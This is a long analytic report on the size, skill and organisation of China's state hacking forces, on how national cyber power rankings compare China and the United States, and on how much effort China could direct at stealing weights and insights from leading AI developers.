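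These moves hurt one company without weakening the country. Chinese reports to Microsoft rose from an average of 18 a month before 2021 to 22 a month afterwards. China would lose capacity only if its top hackers emigrated, retired or stopped cooperating. Some may object to carrying out attacks. Qidan He, a well-known contest winner, reportedly lost a job at the online retailer Pinduoduo in 2021 for refusing to do so, and other prominent hackers publicly took He's side. Benincasa could not tell whether they would also refuse to help the security services. They have little choice about handing over flaws, because China's rules give organisations only 48 hours to tell the authorities about a zero-day.

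Contest results also suggest that the top group is small. At Pwn2Own, an annual contest in Vancouver, one Chinese team won 13 percent of the prize money in 2014, and teams from Qihoo and Tencent won nearly 80 percent in 2017. By 2018 the Chinese government had barred the country's researchers from competing abroad. In 2022 and 2023 nobody at Pwn2Own tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel, which Benincasa attributes to the absence of the Chinese teams that specialised in them. Money could be another reason, since researchers elsewhere may have had better offers than the prize. In *Crash (exploit) and burn*, DeSombre Bernsen (2025), who testified in 2022 as Winnona DeSombre, found that exploiting zero-days was becoming harder and more expensive.

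All this evidence comes from people who work in public. Contracted hackers rarely enter contests or claim bounties. Benincasa thinks this could mean they are less skilled at attacking Apple, Google and Microsoft products, but calls the evidence "rather thin". A hacker who planned to use a flaw would have no reason to report it to the company that could fix it.

The reports also don't show how many flaws end up in attacks. Chinese researchers reported 22 flaws a month to Microsoft alone, or about 260 a year, far more than the 12 zero-days that Google attributed to Chinese espionage groups in 2023. Google's count is probably too low. Many reported flaws are also of little use to an attacker until someone combines them with others, which takes more skill than finding one.

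### The early hackers

The history of the industry shows the same concentration. RUSI's *The 40 'Red Hackers' Who Shaped China’s Cyber Ecosystem*, Benincasa's summary of another ETH Zurich study, follows 40 members of the patriotic hacker groups of the 1990s and 2000s. Groups such as the Honker Union and the Green Army attracted thousands of users, but small inner circles did the technical work. Some of the 40 founded security companies, including NSFOCUS and Knownsec, and others helped build security teams at Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

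Several of the 40 went into state hacking, including the heads of i-Soon and Integrity Technology and Tan Dailin, a central figure in the hacking group APT41. Kozy dates the main wave of recruitment to 2003, when the PLA, the MSS and private firms hired extensively from the patriotic groups. The security company Topsec recruited the Honker Union's founder, and its competitor Venustech hired many members of two other groups.

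Forty people would be 0.2 percent of the middle estimate of 20,000 people working on intrusions. But Benincasa chose these 40 because they were influential, so their careers can't show that nobody else mattered. The companies they founded also needed many other employees. The study is better evidence that personal contacts were important. Many of those who went into state hacking already knew one another, and their networks influenced how people and tools moved between groups.

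### Simple methods that work

DeSombre told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that people who compare countries' hackers often commit the "fallacy of sophistication". They rank a country low because its hackers use simple methods, such as phishing emails, even when those methods work. A typical comparison is between ordinary Chinese intrusions and Stuxnet, the very complex program, allegedly American and Israeli, that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. DeSombre thought it mattered far more whether an operation achieved its goal than how sophisticated it was.

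Chinese hackers often use simple methods. They adapt malware that anybody can find online, and DeSombre found them exploiting flaws for which fixes had been known since 2017. Smeets (2022) recounts in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that Rob Joyce, who once led the NSA's hacking unit, said persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Smeets adds that software makers take an average of 150 days to fix flaws in industrial control systems, and customers then take more time to install the fixes. A force with enough people to try thousands of networks will find some that are still vulnerable.

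Having many operators helps most when time is short. After the White House announced the Microsoft Exchange flaws in 2021, the number of observed Chinese attacks using them rose sharply. DeSombre thought the hackers were trying to enter as many computers as possible before the victims could protect themselves. Software can find vulnerable servers, but people still have to decide which victims are worth keeping access to and what to take from them.

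Routine collection for provincial bureaus and local police also takes a lot of labour. i-Soon sold these customers access to individual mailboxes, and somebody has to keep reading each one. A bureau that watches twice as many exiles needs roughly twice as much labour. Kozy says that after the 2008 Beijing Olympics, when the MSS's budget also grew, hacking increased sharply against Tibetans, Uyghurs and other groups that the party considers threats.

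Simple methods are not a sign of weakness, as DeSombre's argument shows, but they don't prove hidden skill either. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets compares hacking to stealing a handbag from a car. Anyone with a hammer can steal one from a parked car on a quiet night, but stealing one from a particular car while it is moving, at two in the afternoon, takes a great deal of preparation. Similarly, a beginner can break into some network somewhere, but only a capable team can disrupt a chosen network at a chosen time. Smeets also points out that good hackers use the easiest trick that works and save better ones for harder targets, so outsiders may never see the best methods of a force that mostly attacks weak networks.

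### What a force needs besides operators

Smeets, a researcher at ETH Zurich, divides the requirements of a military hacking force into five elements:

- People: operators, developers and flaw-finders, but also testers, linguists, analysts, strategists and lawyers.
- Exploits: code that takes advantage of flaws, including known flaws that victims have not fixed.
- Tools: the other software that operators use, for example to control a computer once they are inside.
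- Infrastructure: servers for running operations, databases of possible targets, and cyber ranges for testing and training.
- Organisational structure: the rules and working relationships that determine who may attack what, and whether military hackers can learn from the intelligence services.

Smeets considers people the most important element, but they can do little without the other elements. To sabotage machinery, for example, a force needs engineers who understand the machinery and somewhere to test the attack. Before launching Stuxnet, the United States and Israel built a copy of Iran's centrifuge plant to test their code.

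An invented example shows why extra operators may add nothing. Suppose a force has these limits:

| Element | Intrusions it can support in a year |
|---|---|
| Operators | 500 |
| Exploits and tools | 400 |
| Servers and relay devices | 300 |
| Analysts and translators | 200 |

This force can make full use of only 200 intrusions a year. If it doubled its operators, it could attempt more break-ins but would still make full use of only 200. If it hired 50 percent more analysts and translators, it could use 300, and servers would then become the limit. Real forces are more flexible because they can store stolen data for later or replace a missing exploit with a phishing email. But the example shows how two forces of the same size can achieve very different results.

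Smeets says that a figure of "50 people or 500 hackers" means little unless one knows how skilled they are, and that they can lose their skills without practice. Some countries believed six weeks was enough to train military operators, while others concluded that it took at least a year. A force that doubled its staff in a year might therefore gain little at first, especially if its best operators had to teach the recruits.

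Chinese operators have the advantage of practicing on real targets. Smeets contrasts Russian units, which have attacked real networks for years, with military cyber commands in some NATO countries that have never carried out a disruptive operation. By the same reasoning, routine work gives Chinese operators experience they could not get on a cyber range. Some routine operators may later become experts, though nobody has published figures on how many do.

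### How tools spread scarce skill

ShadowPad, a backdoor that appeared in 2015, shows how a few developers can equip many groups. In *ShadowPad*, Hsieh and Chen found at least five clusters of hacking activity that had used it since 2017. Its seller offered it privately to a limited set of customers, who could not add new features to its control program. Most of about a hundred samples contained only the basic modules for installing the backdoor and communicating with it, and Hsieh and Chen concluded that the seller probably charged separately for the rest.

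Very few people may have written ShadowPad. Hsieh and Chen identified a possible author, a hacker known as "whg", who had written its predecessor, PlugX. They suspected that Tan Dailin, who had worked with whg since 2005, either helped to develop ShadowPad or had privileged access to it. Yet its users included groups affiliated with both the MSS and the PLA, according to Secureworks' *ShadowPad Malware Analysis*.

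Some of these groups stopped developing their own backdoors once they had ShadowPad. If five groups each needed four developers to maintain a backdoor, they would need 20 people, while a shared one might need only four, freeing the other 16 for other work. The researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade explained in Dark Reading's *ShadowPad Malware Platform Proves a Threat to Watch* that quality would improve too, because groups that write their own tools may have weaker developers and make mistakes.

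A good tool can stay useful for a decade. In March 2025 Google found hackers using PlugX against diplomats in Southeast Asia (Whitsell, 2025). ShadowPad has also gained new functions, including a custom module that turns victims' servers into relays for further attacks (Check Point Research, *Inside Ink Dragon*, 2025). Using such a module takes much less skill than writing it.

Exploits spread in a similar way. In early 2021, one for Microsoft Exchange spread among MSS and PLA groups. Kozy suspected that a Chinese security company had misused the advance notice Microsoft gives its partners. DeSombre Bernsen found that China generally gets more out of an exploit by continuing to use it after the flaw becomes public, while American buyers emphasize stealth and accuracy more. Many of the roughly 30 people interviewed for that study came from the United States and its closest intelligence partners,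 so its account of Chinese practice is less direct.

Sharing also carries a risk, because once defenders learn to recognise ShadowPad, they can search for it everywhere, and one discovery may expose several groups. Generative AI could become another way to spread skill. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes a China-aligned group that used it to improve a public exploit.

### Which tasks grow with headcount

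The table shows estimates of what would happen if China doubled the number of people with ordinary skills and kept the same top specialists. The last column is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Task | Main limit | Likely effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and reading mailboxes | Staff time | Nearly doubles |
| Translating and sorting stolen data | Staff time and subject knowledge | Large increase |
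| Keeping access to many networks | Staff time and servers | Increases until servers run short |
| Scanning for known flaws | Software and servers | Small increase |
| Writing malware for many groups | A few developers | Little change |
| Finding zero-days in well-defended products | A few researchers | Little change |
| Disrupting a chosen industrial system on a set date | Specialists, testing and planning | Little change |

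The total could still affect the last three tasks indirectly, because a larger force is more likely to include exceptional people. If one recruit in 5,000 were as talented as a top flaw-finder, a force of 20,000 would have four such people and a force of 40,000 would have eight. But even an exact headcount would leave out top researchers who supply flaws without joining the forces. Losing China's 50 best flaw-finders would reduce a total of 20,000 by at most 0.25 percent, but it might halve the country's supply of new flaws in phones and browsers.

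## National cyber power rankings

National cyber power rankings combine skill, people, organisation and industry into one result for each country. The best known is the National Cyber Power Index from Harvard's Belfer Center, which placed the United States first and China second in both 2020 and 2022. The index is poor evidence of how many hackers China has, because staff numbers make up only a small part of the score. In 2026 Dutch military intelligence judged China equal to the United States in offensive operations. This judgement covers only part of cyber power, which also includes defence and industry.

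### The Belfer index

To build a composite index, researchers choose what to measure, convert the measurements to a common scale and combine them using weights. Voo, Hemani and colleagues (2020), in *National Cyber Power Index 2020*, scored 30 countries on seven objectives that governments pursue by cyber means:

- Watching groups inside the country
- Defending national networks
- Controlling information at home and abroad
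- Collecting foreign intelligence
- Building up domestic industry, including by stealing trade secrets
- Destroying or disabling an adversary's infrastructure
- Shaping international norms and technical standards

Only the sixth objective counts as offence. A Chinese operator who steals diplomatic cables adds to the intelligence score, and one who steals engine designs adds to the industry score.

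For each objective, Voo and colleagues multiplied a country's capability by its intent, then added up the results:

*index score = (capability 1 × intent 1) + (capability 2 × intent 2) + … + (capability 7 × intent 7)*

The ranking used 27 indicators of capability, from malware infection rates to the number of large technology companies. For most objectives, half of the intent score came from national strategies and official statements. The other half depended on whether anyone had publicly attributed an operation with that objective to the country. One such operation earned full marks, so a country with one received the same score for this half as a country with hundreds.

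China had the highest overall intent score, 80.3 out of 100, ahead of the United States with 76.7. The United States ranked first in overall capability, and China ranked second. When Voo and colleagues combined intent and capability, the United States led on four objectives and China on three (domestic surveillance, defence and industry). The Record's *Harvard Researchers Say These Countries Have the Greatest Cybersecurity Skills* (2020) reported that the American score was at least double that of all but three countries.

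The offence indicators included the number of attacks attributed to the state, the country's military cyber doctrine, the age of its cyber command and the publicly reported number of military cyber staff. High-tech exports also counted, because a country could cut them off to slow or halt an adversary's capabilities. Several of these indicators are weak evidence of an ability to attack. For example, a cyber command more than five years old earned full marks for age, regardless of what it had done.

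Russia came first in offensive capability, followed by the United States, China, Germany and Britain. Multiplying capability by intent changed the order to the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Britain scored highest on offensive intent because it openly acknowledged having destructive capabilities and had used them. China, which officially opposes all cyberattacks, came seventh on intent. Britain therefore overtook China in the combined offensive ranking partly because it was more open about what it does.

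### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose an index covers only offence and defence, and two invented countries have these scores:

| | Offence | Defence | Total with equal weights | Total if offence counts for three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 77.5 |
| Country B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Country B leads under equal weights, but Country A leads if offence counts for more. Neither set of weights is wrong. A government worried about being attacked would care most about a rival's offence, while one choosing an ally might prefer the stronger defender.

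An index can also leave a factor out, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. In 2011 the Economist Intelligence Unit and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton ranked 19 large economies on law, economic and social conditions, technology and industry's use of technology. According to GovLoop's *The Cyber Power Index*, Britain came first, the United States second, China 13th and Russia 14th. Users could adjust the weights, but no adjustment would have shown China's strength in hacking, because the index did not measure offence.

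The Belfer ranking is less sensitive to weights than the invented example. Voo and colleagues recalculated it with equal weights for every capability and found no substantial change. The choice of indicators seems to matter more, judging by the next edition.

### China's fall in defence

*National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) added an eighth objective, amassing wealth through theft and ransom, and used 29 capability indicators. The United States and China kept the top two places, but other countries' rankings changed considerably in two years. Vietnam rose from 20th to 8th, Iran from 22nd to 10th and Ukraine from 29th to 12th. Vietnam's capability hardly changed, but its rank for intent rose from 16th to 3rd.

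In defence, China fell from first place to 21st. On defensive capability alone, it fell from first to 29th out of 30, ahead of only Vietnam. Chinese networks can't have deteriorated that much in two years. The new edition stopped counting internet speeds and the ease of hiring skilled staff, and added a measure of how well the public understands cyber risks. Voo and colleagues warned that a lower rank does not mean a country has become weaker in absolute terms, and attributed most falls to new public information about other countries. But the changed indicators probably explain more of a fall this large.

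The 2022 edition also acknowledged that the index could not measure sophistication. Experts had complained that the first edition gave a crude attack the same score as a highly sophisticated one, but Voo and colleagues concluded that public data could not solve the problem, partly because the best operations may never become public. They also expected secretive countries, including China, to rank too low in areas such as espionage and destructive attacks. The Belfer Center does not appear to have published a newer edition.

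### What a rank implies about size

Staff numbers have little influence on the Belfer ranking. In 2020 the number of military cyber staff counted towards two of the seven objectives, each of which had at least five capability indicators. It therefore made up at most about 6 percent of a country's overall capability score.

The conversion to a common scale removes most of the information about size. For each indicator, the country with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. Suppose the lowest country has no cyber staff, the United States has 6,000 and China has the most, with 60,000. China would score 1 and the United States 0.1. If China had 120,000 instead, it would still score 1 and the American score would fall to 0.05, so a reader can't work out China's headcount from its score.

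The staff figures come from public reports, so the ranking can't independently confirm those reports. The figures also cover only the military. Voo and colleagues did not include mercenary groups, which leaves out companies such as i-Soon, although attacks by such companies may count if investigators attribute them to the state. Because the MSS relies so heavily on contractors, a ranking that left them out would be a particularly poor guide to the size of China's forces.

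### The IISS tiers

In 2021, the IISS published *Cyber Capabilities and National Power*, which contains written assessments of 15 countries and sorts them into three tiers without calculating a score. First-tier countries had world-leading strengths in every category, including strategy, intelligence, network security, digital industry and offence. Second-tier countries had world-leading strengths in some categories. Third-tier countries had strengths in some categories and serious weaknesses in others.

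The IISS put only the United States in its first tier, because no other country met the standard in every category. One weak category is enough to keep a country out of that tier, however good its hackers are. Britain was in the second tier with China, even though the IISS credited Britain with "world-class strengths" in cybersecurity and cyber-intelligence. The IISS considered China's core network defences weak compared with American ones, whereas Voo and colleagues had ranked China first in defence a year earlier.

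The IISS also forecast that the United States would stay ahead of China for at least ten years, mainly because of its lead in digital industry. The Financial Times reported this under the headline "China's cyber power at least a decade behind the U.S.", which Beecroft quotes. The headline describes the size of the current gap, whereas the forecast is about how long the United States will stay ahead, and China could close most of the gap in that time. A second volume in 2023 covered ten other countries and did not reassess China.

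Beecroft thought the study valuable but objected to comparing countries that pursue different strategies. China prefers operations that avoid direct confrontation, and it wants control over information as a whole, including what its own citizens can read. A comparison based on American priorities could miss much of this. The objection applies more to judging hackers' success than to counting them, but it is still a good reason not to treat a country's tier as a prediction of whether it would win a conflict.

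### The UN index

The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, publishes the Global Cybersecurity Index. It measures how committed governments are to protecting their own countries, using answers the governments provide. A country can score well by passing cybersecurity laws and setting up a response team. The index does not count attacks or the size of a country's hacking force.

In the 2018 edition, Britain came first and the United States second, while China was not in the top ten. Lithuania came fourth but was near the bottom of the 2020 Belfer index. Both results are reasonable, since a small country can protect itself well without attacking anyone. The 2024 edition replaced ranks with tiers and put 46 countries in the highest one. China's position in this index is therefore no evidence about the strength or size of its hacking forces.

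### The Dutch assessment

The Dutch military intelligence service, the MIVD, concluded in its annual report that China had drawn level with the United States in offensive cyber capabilities. The Dutch defence minister sent the report to parliament on 21 April 2026 (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026, *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD*). Security Boulevard's *Dutch Intelligence Warns China’s Cyber Capabilities Now Equal to the US* described the conclusion as going further than any earlier public assessment by a Western intelligence service.

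The MIVD gave the PLA's 2024 reorganisation as a reason for the improvement. It said the change had allowed Chinese hackers to keep adapting their tools and infrastructure throughout 2025, and that China could now combine hacking with military operations more effectively. It also reported that several teams within one PLA unit had competed to find flaws in the same type of edge device, a category that includes routers and firewalls. Such competition may find flaws faster, but it also duplicates work, so the number of flaws found does not rise in proportion to headcount.

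According to the MIVD, the Netherlands detects only a limited share of Chinese operations against its interests. SC Media's *Chinese, US cyber capabilities reportedly on par* quotes the service as calling detection, response and mitigation "often inadequate". If the MIVD is right, a ranking that counts publicly attributed attacks will miss most of what China does. The press accounts do not explain how the MIVD estimated the share, which is difficult because the total includes undetected operations.

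The MIVD's judgement deserves more weight than a think tank's because the service has classified sources and investigates Chinese intrusions itself. But comparing China with the United States also requires knowledge of American capabilities, which even a close ally sees only in part. The MIVD's examples are mostly espionage, such as intrusions into the routers of small internet providers. The Belfer index would count these as intelligence collection, so China could match the United States in the MIVD's assessment and still trail it on the Belfer measure of offence.

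### Peer competitor or rival

The idea that China is a peer of the United States is older than the Dutch report. In 2020 Eric Rosenbach, then co-director of the Belfer Center, told CyberScoop that China was "almost at a peer level with the U.S." Shah goes further in a 2026 CSIS commentary, arguing that China is now a peer because of its sophistication, scale, stealth and strategy, and that it "even outpaces the United States" in some areas, such as offence.

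The evidence for a Chinese lead is weaker than the evidence for parity. Shah cites the Dutch judgement to support a Chinese lead, but it describes the two countries as equal. Shah's better argument is that China has many private researchers who look for software flaws and must report them to the state. Shah thinks this gives China more speed and scale than America's rigid procurement allows, and lets its forces recover faster than the United States can disrupt them. But outsiders see too little of American hacking to compare the two forces properly. Shah also cautions that China is "not invincible" and has economic and political weaknesses.

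Ferren and colleagues put more emphasis on American failings. They describe a "widening asymmetry" in which China can threaten systems that the United States depends on, while the United States has neither adequate defences nor a credible deterrent. American operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without seriously reducing China's capacity. On this account, China could gain an advantage without hiring more hackers if American water and power companies continued to neglect their networks.

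The table separates overall power from offence.

| Assessment | China overall | China in offence |
|---|---|---|
| Belfer index, 2020 | Second of 30 | Third in capability, fourth with intent included |
| IISS, 2021 | Second of three tiers | Behind the United States |
| Belfer index, 2022 | Second of 30 | Third in capability |
| MIVD, 2026 | Not compared | Level with the United States |
| CSIS, 2026 | Peer competitor | Ahead in some areas |
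| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026 | Rivals the American apparatus | Not ranked separately |

Parity in offence is plausible, but the case for overall parity is weaker. China would also have to match American digital industry and protect its own networks as well as the United States does. Ferren and colleagues say the United States still leads in AI, though only by months. The sources disagree about both countries' defences. The 2022 Belfer index ranked American defensive capability first of 30, while Ferren and colleagues consider American networks dangerously exposed. Both assessments could be true if every other country's networks are exposed too.

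### Whether China changed or the yardstick did

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2022 that American analysts had ridiculed Chinese hacking a decade earlier for being simple and sloppy. By 2022, Chinese hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws and reaching victims through their suppliers. The commission attributed the improvement to attention from China's top leaders, reorganisation and investment in the cybersecurity workforce. The PLA's 2024 reorganisation came after the Belfer and IISS assessments, so neither could reflect its effects.

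The two assessments also differ in scope, which explains much of the apparent jump from "second tier" in 2021 to "level" in 2026. The first covered every category, while the second covered only offence. The fairest comparison is between the two organisations' judgements about offence. The IISS thought in 2021 that American offensive capability was probably the most developed in the world, and the MIVD thought in 2026 that China had caught up. That suggests real progress, although the two organisations had different evidence and may have defined offence differently.

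Some of China's rise in the rankings since 2021 reflects capabilities it already had but outsiders discovered only later. Volt Typhoon, for example, was already inside some American networks when Voo and colleagues compiled their first index and when the IISS put China in the second tier, but neither could take this into account. The rankings may need further correction if other operations are discovered.

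## How much effort could be directed at a few AI developers

China could probably mount a large hacking operation against each of the leading AI developers at the same time. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, compares a standard operation by a leading state hacking force to the work of 100 people for a year. Five such operations would take 500 people, or 2.5 percent of the middle estimate of 20,000 people working on intrusions for the Chinese state. The supply of highly skilled people is a tighter limit than the total number of staff. RAND compares a state's top-priority operations to the work of 1,000 exceptional experts over several years, and China may not have that many to spare.

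The main target would be an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND cites reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense and need only enough computing power to run the model.

### People and time in known cases

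American indictments are the best public evidence of how many people work on an operation against a company or sector.

| Case | People charged | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and others (disclosed 2010) | None | Months | Theft of Google's intellectual property; at least 20 other large companies targeted |
| PLA Unit 61398 (charged 2014) | 5 | 2006 to 2014 | Break-ins at five companies and a labour union |
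| Jet engines (charged 2018) | 10 | 2010 to 2015 | Theft of engine data from a French manufacturer and other aerospace companies |
| APT10 (charged 2018) | 2 | 2006 to 2018 | Break-ins at more than 45 technology companies and US agencies, and at IT service providers |
| Equifax (charged 2020) | 4 | May to July 2017 | Personal data of about 145 million Americans |
| APT31 (charged 2024) | 7 | About 14 years | Break-ins at companies and email accounts of officials and critics of China |

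None of these indictments appears to have led to a trial, so the details are prosecutors' allegations.

The number of people charged in a case is a minimum for the size of the group behind it, because prosecutors can more easily gather evidence against someone who registered a server or logged in to a victim's network than against a translator or manager. They charged about one person in twelve at i-Soon, but only one in 400 at Unit 61398 if the unit had 2,000 people, so there is no standard multiplier for estimating staff numbers from the number of defendants.

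But the whole group did not necessarily work on each victim. The five PLA officers had six known victims over eight years. The 14 years in the APT31 case cover an entire espionage programme with thousands of targets.

The hack of Equifax, a credit-reporting company, is the most useful case for estimating effort because it had one victim and lasted a short time. Four people working full time for 11 weeks would amount to less than one person-year. If those four did only a tenth of the work, the whole operation took about eight person-years. But Equifax was an easy target because it had not fixed a publicly known flaw, and a better-defended company might require far more preparation.

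The comparison of staff with victims at Unit 61398 gave a similar scale, between 10 and 100 people per victim.

### RAND's levels of attacker

RAND's study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, sorts hacking operations into five operational capacity levels. OC1 and OC2 cover amateurs and lone professionals. The three higher levels are the ones that matter for a state:

| Level | Typical operation | Comparable to | Time | Budget |
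|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state forces | 100 people from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with exceptional expertise | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budget per person is $100,000 at OC3 and OC4 but $1 million at OC5. Even if an OC5 operation lasted three years, it would have over three times as much per person each year as an OC4 operation. It would also use infrastructure and access that the state had built over decades, which Beijing couldn't create quickly by reassigning staff.

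RAND set the levels in consultation with experts. It interviewed 32 people for the study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Only six interviewees worked on information security for national security agencies, and they were probably the best placed to know how many people a state assigns to one target. The tenfold steps between levels also suggest that the figures are rough orders of magnitude. RAND describes the levels as thresholds along a continuum.

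The definitions describe how capable an operation is, which may not match how many people it employs. Forty people with excellent tools could do work comparable to that of 100. The comparison will also become less useful as AI does more of the work.

After setting the levels, RAND asked experts how feasible each type of attack would be at each level. It collected their scores, showed them the tentative results and held workshops to debate them. The published scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The study is therefore a useful summary of informed opinion, but it can't confirm that real Chinese operations have 100 people.

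*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), kept the structure of five security levels matched to five levels of attacker and adapted it to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The OC3 to OC5 figures do not appear to have been publicly revised using actual team sizes.

### An allocation from the bottom-up total

A simple calculation gives the number of people who might work on AI developers in an ordinary year:

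*people on AI = total × share on foreign targets × share of those on US technology × share of those on AI*

The totals in the next table are the low, middle and high bottom-up estimates. The shares are guesses.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on intrusions | 6,500 | 20,000 | 97,000 |
| Share on foreign targets | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Of those, share on US technology | 5% | 10% | 20% |
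| Of those, share on AI | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| **People on AI** | **7** | **120** | **3,900** |

The middle result, 120 people, is slightly more than the 100 in an OC4 operation, but they would have several targets. Divided equally among five developers, they would form teams of 24, between OC3 and OC4 in size. Some would probably target chip designers or university laboratories instead. The low result is too few people for one OC3 team, while the high result would be enough for almost four OC5 operations by headcount alone.

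Little evidence supports any of the shares. About 70 percent of the break-ins in FireEye's study were in the United States, which would support a much higher American share than the table assumes. But the firm's coverage was uneven, and many of the victims were not technology companies. i-Soon's customers, by contrast, wanted data on Asian ministries.

The guesses about priorities affect the result more than the headcount does. The high headcount total is about 15 times the low one, while the three shares together account for a fortyfold difference. A government can also change its priorities much faster than it can train hackers, so an ordinary year is a poor guide to what China could do if its leaders made AI their top priority.

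It is therefore more informative to calculate what share of the force China would have to commit:

| Operation | People | Share of 6,500 | Share of 20,000 | Share of 97,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC4 against one developer | 100 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| OC4 against five developers | 500 | 8% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| OC5 against one developer | 1,000 | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| OC5 against five developers | 5,000 | 77% | 25% | 5% |

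Even the low estimate leaves enough people for OC4 operations against all five developers. An OC5 operation against one developer would be a serious but possible commitment. Running five at once would take a quarter of the people in the middle estimate for years, which is hard to imagine outside a national emergency.

These percentages could overstate the burden on the hacking forces, because RAND's 100 or 1,000 people include specialists in human intelligence and physical operations. Most of these specialists would come from parts of the state that the bottom-up total does not count. But not everyone in that total of 20,000 is available, since more than half belong to the PLA. If only the MSS, the police and their contractors did the job, there would be about 9,000 people to choose from, and an OC5 operation would need 11 percent of them.

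Cost is unlikely to stop China from directing a large hacking effort at a few AI developers. At the $1,000 a month that many i-Soon hackers seem to have earned, 100 people would cost $1.2 million a year, leaving most of an OC4 budget for software flaws, servers and other expenses. Even $1 billion in a single year would equal 0.4 percent of China's official defence budget for 2026.

### What limits concentration

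Beijing can't freely reassign its hackers. i-Soon alone worked for at least 43 MSS and police bureaus, which wanted information for their own cases. A provincial bureau that pays a contractor to watch exiles has little reason to give up that work so that another agency can attack an AI developer. The PLA's regional bases have their own military targets, and their commanders would probably resist losing good operators while preparing for a war over Taiwan.

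Rivalry can also put more people on a target than a central planner would choose, as it did when PLA teams competed to find flaws in the same type of device. If the MSS and the PLA each wanted an AI model, both might go after the same developer without telling each other. More people would be involved, but they would duplicate much of the work.

A shortage of highly skilled people is probably the most important limit on OC5 operations. RAND defines these operations as requiring people whose expertise is "years ahead of the (public) state of the art". If 1 percent of the 20,000 were that good, China would have 200 such people, a fifth of the number needed for one operation. To reach 1,000 without outside help, 5 percent would have to be that good, and all of them would have to leave their other work. Private researchers could help by supplying flaws, but a handful of people find many of those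 flaws too.

A small number of entry points also limits how many people can do useful work. There are only a few leading developers, and each can concentrate its defences on the systems that hold its weights. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage, so copying one takes time and may attract attention. Adding operators would not remove a developer's limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, or its requirement that a second employee approve access to weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in its February 2026 risk report that it has both controls.

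However, the number of entry points is growing. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's next report, Anthropic expects defence to become harder as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security is uneven. More data centres would give a large force more targets, so extra operators could become more useful.

Extra teams also make detection more likely. Suppose each team has a 10 percent chance of copying a model's weights within a year and a 30 percent chance of being detected, and that the teams' results are independent.

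| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance that defenders detect at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99% |

The first ten teams raise the chance of success from zero to 65 percent, and the next ten add only 23 percentage points. Real teams would probably add less. Chinese groups share tools and flaws, so one failure could affect several teams, and a developer that discovered one intruder would search for others.

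Discovery would be a serious setback if Beijing wanted long-term access to a developer's research, but would matter much less if it wanted a single copy of a model, because the developer can't recall stolen weights. Even if Beijing no longer minds blame for ordinary espionage, as DeSombre thought, the theft of a leading AI model might provoke a much stronger American response, and Chinese leaders would have to consider that.

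After stealing a model's weights, China would gain little by keeping 1,000 people on the same developer, because a second copy adds almost nothing. But the stolen model would lose value as newer ones appeared. China would need repeated access to keep up, which favours a small permanent team over a brief surge.

### Reasons for a surge

China's leaders consider the most capable American models important. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the MSS, wrote in an official journal that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen presented the models as a threat to Chinese infrastructure but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

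The article is not evidence that Chen ordered an operation against either company, but an intelligence service that regards two models as a threat to the country would probably try to learn about them. The MSS would have reason to obtain the models for offense and also for defense, since its staff could then find out which Chinese systems the models could break into.

Recent discoveries by AI companies have made stealing from them more valuable. The NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed findings by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A foreign intelligence service would want those findings even if it had no use for the models, and the findings might fit in a short document.

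Anthropic argues, according to ai.rud.is's summary, that stricter customer checks and defences against imitation make it more expensive to extract a model's abilities through ordinary use, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. This is plausible, though a Chinese company that lost access to Claude could instead switch to another model or do more of its own research.

Insiders can reduce the number of hackers an operation needs, and a state can use both together. In the jet-engine case, prosecutors charged MSS officers, hackers and two employees of the French manufacturer's office in Suzhou, and alleged that one of the employees installed malware on the company's network.

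China might not need hackers to obtain AI developers' know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can convey some algorithmic insights in a few lines of code or a brief conversation. The relevant count would then be of China's intelligence officers and recruiters, whom estimates of its hacking forces leave out. Model weights are harder for one person to take because of their size and the approval rules around them.

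Developers are treating insiders as a serious threat. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community to monitor risks among its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command and the NSA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These measures don't show how many Chinese agents are trying to get into the companies.

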